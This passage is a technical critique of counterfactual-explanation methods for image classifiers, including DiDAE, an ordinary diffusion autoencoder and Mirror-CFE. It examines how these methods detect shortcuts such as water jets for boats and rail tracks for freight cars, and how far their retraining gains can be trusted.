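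The best evidence that the classifier relied on water jets comes from retraining it on edited images, as with the artificial squares. Average accuracy across the four combinations of boat and water jet rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. On real photographs without a jet, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, while on those with one it rose only from 98.8% to 99.3%. We would expect this pattern if retraining had made the classifier less dependent on jets.

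But the test was favourable to DiDAE because the researchers used the same dictionary direction to plant the shortcut and to look for it. They say that finding it again is a check on the ranking, not a discovery. A natural shortcut may not match any single direction as closely.

### Editing CLIP codes to explain a DINOv3 classifier

The boat classifier is a linear classifier on the features of DINOv3, a network trained on images without captions or labels. It doesn't use CLIP, so a verified flip means that an edit made in one network's codes also changed a decision based on another network's features. This makes it less likely that the edit merely exploits a quirk of CLIP.

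The difference between the networks also limits what the edits can reveal. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compares CLIP with DINO, an earlier network in the DINOv3 family, by looking for pairs of images whose codes are similar in one network but not the other. CLIP grouped images by the type of object or the text in them, even when their style differed. DINO was more sensitive to colour schemes and less sensitive to orientation. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs that look clearly different to people but have nearly identical CLIP codes, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

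Neither paper tested DINOv3, but the problem could easily apply here. Suppose the boat classifier responds to the hull's shade of red, and CLIP gives nearly the same code to boats painted different shades of red. Then no direction in the dictionary can change the shade by much, and the noise code will tend to preserve it in every edited image. The ranking would never include hull colour, but the water-jet edits could still pass all three checks.

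### Rail tracks and the limits of a named direction

For freight cars and passenger cars, the researchers trained a DINOv3 classifier on ImageNet photographs without planting a shortcut. Only four directions had any verified flips. The top one, named "bin", changed the body of the car, so they counted it as legitimate evidence for the class. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, followed by graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues had already identified graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the researchers describe the rail-track shortcut as new.

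The counterfactuals showed that the direction named "tracks" responded specifically to a central view down a receding track, rather than to rails anywhere in the picture. Names based on the images where a direction is most active can mislead. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the image patches where a CLIP direction is active are often not the ones that cause the activity. One direction seemed to detect an open mouth, but its activity also depended on the eyes and nose.

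The evidence that the classifier relies on tracks is weaker than the evidence for water jets. Many track edits recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails, and often no car was left. The classifier then labeled the empty track a freight car, but its only other option was passenger car. If the edit also changed the lighting, the background and the camera angle, any of these could have flipped the label.

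The researchers suggest that ImageNet is difficult because photographs of one class can look so different. Moving in a straight line through the code may require a jump from one kind of scene to another, whereas faces and squares change more gradually. They haven't tested this explanation.

Neuhaus and colleagues used a more direct test. They call a shortcut harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict a class when the object is absent, and they checked this on real photographs that showed, for example, a bird feeder but no hummingbird. The same test could work for tracks with a classifier that has many classes. For the two-class classifier, comparing photographs of similar trains with and without a view down the track would be more informative.

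Retraining on the track edits raised average accuracy across the four combinations of car and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. This gain removed about a fifth of the remaining error, but it may depend on very few photographs. Before retraining, the classifier had misclassified 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. If the average was computed on these photographs, correcting the single freight car would raise it by 0.9 points, slightly more than the reported improvement. The edited images also kept their original labels, so the retraining set may have included images labeled "passenger car" in which no car was left.

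The researchers acknowledge that verification confirms only that a coefficient moved, not that the direction is meaningful to people. A person still has to look at the edited images and decide whether a direction represents the class or a shortcut. For the ImageNet tests, the paper's first author did this. Even a clear direction with many verified flips can mislead, because the decoder may also change other features, as in the two-pixel example.

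### When the classifier uses the edited code

The copy is unnecessary if the classifier is already a linear function of the codes that DiDAE edits. The researchers compared such classifiers with separate ResNet-18 networks trained on images. The table gives the Gain, the share of errors that retraining removed, for the artificial squares and for blond hair. It also includes results from Bender and Morik, whose version used a different step size and stored image detail less accurately.

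| | Squares, separate ResNet-18 | Squares, linear on codes | Blond hair, separate ResNet-18 | Blond hair, linear on codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, October | 79.2 | 84.7 | 32.7 | 70.6 |
| Gain, January | 82.6 | 70.4 | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| accuracy before retraining, January | 51.1% | 73.4% | 74.3% | 55.0% |
| accuracy after retraining, January | 91.9% | 92.4% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| edits that flip the classifier and a second network, January | 17.5% | 22.5% | 42.0% | 49.0% |

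In October, the linear classifiers had the higher Gain in both tasks, but the difference on squares is not reliable because it comes from a single training run and the order was reversed in January. In addition, the researchers had trained the encoder for squares to predict the square's brightness and position and the background's brightness, so the linear classifier started from codes designed to contain the right answer.

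The difference for blond hair is much larger and appears in both versions, but the classifiers started at different accuracies. In January, the linear classifier was only 55.0% accurate before retraining, so it had many more errors to remove. After retraining, it was still less accurate than the ResNet-18, although its Gain was nearly twice as high. (The January figures also aren't fully consistent, because a rise from 74.3% to 78.3% is a Gain of about 16, not 20.4.) Retraining also changes only one layer in a linear classifier, whereas it can change the whole network in a ResNet-18. Because of these differences, the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing a representation.

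The last row of the table bears more directly on whether an explanation transfers. Sharing the representation raised the share of successful edits by only five to seven percentage points, which also suggests that decoding causes much of the loss. With the January rule, every edited code flips the linear classifier by construction, and there is no copy that could be wrong. Yet fewer than half of the decoded images flipped both that classifier and a second network. Some may have flipped the classifier alone, so the share lost in decoding could be smaller than these figures imply.

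The noise code is one possible explanation. The researchers found that when it carries nearly the whole image, the decoder largely ignores changes to the semantic code. They therefore amplified the effect of the edited code on ImageNet, which makes edits more visible but also makes the decoded change larger than the one the copy evaluated. Results on faces also depend on how image detail is stored. In one run, switching from the older method to the newer one raised the Gain for blond hair from 21.3 to 32.7, while on the squares the same switch lowered it from 88.6 to 79.2.

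Even when the classifier uses the edited code, one direction may not contain everything the code represents about a feature. The researchers removed the shortcut's direction from the codes and retrained the linear classifier, which gave a Gain of 53.4 on the squares and 22.6 on blond hair, much less than retraining on edited images. They explain that large pretrained networks represent the same feature along several directions. Re-encoding an edited image changes the code along all of them, so it can affect a classifier in ways that the original one-direction edit did not.

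### A diffusion autoencoder that flipped no squares

The researchers also compared DiDAE with an ordinary diffusion autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder are trained together. On the squares, the ordinary version never flipped the classifier's prediction in four training runs. With DiDAE, 81.9% of images had a counterfactual that flipped the predictions of both the classifier and a second network.

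The two methods differ in more than whether the encoder was pretrained, so this is weaker evidence for using a pretrained encoder than it looks. The ordinary version moved every code by a fixed amount, which may have been too small. DiDAE's encoder was also trained on the true brightness values. On faces, where its encoder had no such advantage, the gap was small, at 58.9% for DiDAE and 53.6% for the ordinary version. On tissue slides, the figures were 58.3% and 41.8%.

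DiDAE also benefits from how the test counts successes. Each method makes two attempts per image, and only the one with the higher score for the target class counts. DiDAE's attempts follow different directions, while the ordinary version has only one direction and repeats nearly the same edit. In one run on the squares, 50.5% of DiDAE's individual attempts flipped the classifier's prediction, which is about what we would expect if changing the background usually worked and changing the square usually didn't.

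### Using the classifier's own features

Mirror-CFE, the method in *Looking in the mirror*, splits the image classifier f in two instead of using a separate encoder. The last layer is the latent classifier g, and everything before it is the encoder E. For any original image x, the two classifiers therefore use the same features and give the same output, g(E(x)) = f(x).

To turn a 4 into a 9, the method moves the features towards their reflection across the boundary between the two classes, much as Atad and colleagues did with spine scans. A number k gives the position along this path. The features reach the boundary at k = 0.5, and the two classes have swapped probabilities at k = 1. A decoder trained for this classifier draws an image at each position, so people can watch the change as an animation. In one case, the classifier had mistaken a checked coat for a shirt, and the edit towards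 "coat" removed the checks. Many shirts in that dataset have checks, so the classifier may well have used the pattern. Adding checks to other coats would test this.

The only remaining difference is between the score of the edited features and the classifier's score for the decoded image. The decoder's training penalises both this difference and the re-encoding error. On average, the two probabilities differed by 1.4 percentage points for digits, 2.4 for clothing and 1.5 for blood cells. These differences are much smaller than the GdVAE's, though the tasks and measures are not the same.

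A small gap isn't enough, however, because a decoder trained on a classifier's scores can learn to fool it, as Martinsson's did. The same thing happened in Mirror-CFE when the decoder was rewarded for staying close to the original pixels. It produced images that looked unchanged but that the classifier gave the new label. Mirror-CFE replaced that reward with a loss that keeps relative distances similar in features and pixels. For example, if the edited features are twice as far from the original's features as from a real 9's features, the edited image should be roughly twice as far from the original image as from the image of that 9.

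This did not fully solve the problem. The researchers still described as adversarial the examples they showed for blood cells and for two of the three clothing pairs at the first position where the label flipped. Clearer changes appeared only further along, near k = 1. Yet on both datasets 99% of the first flips survived blurring, the paper's numerical test for adversarial changes, so a pattern can evidently survive a blur without looking like the new class.

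The classifier's final features also don't contain enough detail to redraw a large photograph. Mirror-CFE therefore passes features from earlier layers directly to the decoder, which creates the same difficulty as a detailed noise code. When the method passed these features on unchanged, only 3% of edited faces got the intended label. Adding a network that adjusts the earlier features to match the edit raised this to 78%, and restricting the changes to regions important for the two classes raised it to 94%. The edited image therefore depends partly on this added network and the choice of regions, even though the edit starts in the classifier's own features.

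Mirror-CFE's method for choosing regions requires a classifier that averages its features over the whole image just before the last layer. Many convolutional networks do this, but few transformers do. DINOv3 is a transformer, so Mirror-CFE would need a different way of choosing regions before it could explain the classifiers for boats and trains.
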